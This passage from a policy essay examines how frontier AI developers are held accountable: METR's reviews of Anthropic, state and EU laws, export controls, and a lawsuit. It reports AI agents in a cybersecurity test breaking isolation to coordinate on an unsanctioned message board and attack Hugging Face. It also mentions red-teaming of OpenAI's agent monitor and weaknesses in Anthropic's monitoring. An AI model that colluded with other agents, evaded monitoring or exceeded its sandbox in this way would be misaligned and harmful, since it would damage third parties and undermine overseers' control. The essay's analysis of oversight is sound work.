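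The access was still valuable because it let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's own estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

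METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once:

- **May 2026.** METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk.
- **20 October.** METR published a review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of the August report. Misalignment means that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess in that review was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence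 suggested.
- **5 November.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the role.

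Gyges questions METR's independence from Anthropic, citing friendships between their staff and the valuable free tokens. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

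METR accepts some of this. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should ease its staff shortage. In the past, it has also denied claiming to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight of them.

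The reviews are some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic despite these ties. They do not show whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher, especially since METR has so far agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. An evaluator's independence is also easier to judge when the evaluator can publish its evidence.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner has a legal right to enter the bank, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has neither power, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

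The comparison is unfair to METR in one respect, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential and METR publishes its reviews. Who pays the examiner also matters less than Gyges suggests, since the agency that supervises national banks in the United States is funded mainly by fees from those banks. A bank can sometimes switch supervisors by changing its charter, but it cannot opt out of supervision. METR makes Anthropic easier to examine, but it cannot impose a duty on Anthropic to answer.

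One employee each from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An examiner with legal powers could insist on checking the repairs.

### To whom do developers owe a risk report?

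Anthropic writes that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, but the public is a weak forum in Bovens's sense. People can read and criticise the company's risk reports, but they have no general right to a reply, and the company can ignore the criticism.

Developers first published their safety frameworks voluntarily. These describe how a company will look for catastrophic risks in its models and respond to them. Twelve companies issued one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed these frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in other industries, to find out what each company had committed to do. They note that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as accountability mechanisms.

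California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

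SB 53 therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties. This improves on a voluntary framework, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. An official could easily test whether a company kept the promise "We will delay release until an outside evaluator agrees", but "We will take appropriate precautions" would be harder to test. SB 53 does not stop a company from replacing the first promise with the second if it publishes a justification.

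SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An official can later obtain the removed material if they know to ask for it, but the law does not require an audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's SB 53, but it creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the companies' reports. An office with its own staff can ask the companies follow-up questions, which may not happen if they only publish their frameworks on a website. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people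 are in imminent danger.

In the European Union, the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, providers have had to document how they built and tested these models and give the documents to the AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including outside evaluation in many cases. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full report on each model, while the public may get only a summary.

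The only rules in this group that clearly help with the courier's loan require the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the scoring company did not receive this information, it could complain to the AI Office. The courier herself would still have to put her question to the bank.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less specific. Anthropic signed it in September and describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, so the pledge may have had some effect. But a company could fulfill the pledge by choosing an undemanding evaluator and a narrow scope.

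People who buy shares in an AI developer may have a stronger legal claim to an accurate account of its progress than people who are frightened by that progress. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic filed an amended version of the document that US companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. The document stated that Anthropic had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in such a document.

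### Fines and a lawsuit

The maximum fines under these laws vary widely. In California, only the Attorney General can seek a fine, of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, but $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

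An expected fine of less than $1 million will not deter a company that gains hundreds of millions by releasing a model a month early. The American laws depend more on publicity and employees than on fines. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. This could considerably raise the chance of detecting violations, since an engineer would know about a skipped test long before a regulator does.

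Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents and access to source code, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market there. These powers are much closer to a bank examiner's than METR's are. METR has a contract to give the AI Office technical assistance, so its expertise could contribute to decisions it has no power to make itself.

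California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by the company's AI agents. In July, agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

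Whether the attack was foreseeable could be important. A company can know that agents trained to break into computers need a secure test environment without being able to predict the exact attack. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate in this way, which would be a version of the responsibility gap, but the case is about what its staff did before July with the knowledge that the agents needed a secure test environment.

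A lawsuit can produce a fuller account than an embedded assessment. The court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its managers testify under oath, and OpenAI cannot end the case by withdrawing the state's access. But the case may take years, and a settlement could end it before anyone testifies in public.

SB 53's reporting duty might not have covered an attack of this kind. Most of the incidents on its list involve death, physical injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A break-in that injures nobody would count only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls and so materially increased catastrophic risk, and even then not if an evaluation was designed to provoke that behaviour. A developer could therefore reasonably doubt whether it had to report an incident that a state might later sue over.

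### Two models withdrawn in June

The US Department of Commerce used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to take the fastest and most severe measure against a frontier developer in 2026. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also in June, an executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

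OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. A company may not treat a request as optional after seeing a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks.

The withdrawal shows that the government can impose consequences on a frontier developer. It is doubtful that this held Anthropic to account, because accountability also requires a standard and an exchange of reasons. A developer could not have worked out from the executive order which abilities would get a model withdrawn, or what changes would allow its return. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration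 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government may have had good reasons for acting without a public explanation or a formal hearing. If a model can find serious weaknesses in software, explaining the decision publicly could tell attackers where to look, and waiting for a hearing could be dangerous. Officials may also have given Anthropic a private explanation. That would have made the company answer to the government and allowed it to respond, but customers who lost the models and competitors trying to avoid the same treatment would have learned nothing.

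The Commerce Department also owes an account of how it used its power. American export control law makes this difficult because it exempts such decisions from the usual public consultation requirement and from ordinary court review. Congress could still question the department and, if necessary, see secret evidence. The government could also publish a general standard, such as which capabilities lead to a review, while keeping the details of particular models secret. The AI Office has to work more openly. When it demands information from a provider, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and the provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the CJEU.

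The table sets out what each instrument requires of a developer, who can ask about it and what may follow.

| Instrument | Duty | Forum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Give access on terms the company has agreed to | The evaluators, and readers of their redacted reports | Published criticism |
| White House accord | Partner with outside auditors or evaluators | The White House and the public, informally | Publicity and political pressure |
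| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on risks and incidents | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | The Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Document models, and evaluate and reduce systemic risks in the most capable ones | The AI Office, which companies using a model can complain to | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or withdrawal |
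| California's suit against OpenAI | Answer the claim that its safeguards were inadequate | A court | Whatever the court orders or the parties agree |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Withdraw two models on the government's order | The Commerce Department | Loss of the models for 19 days |
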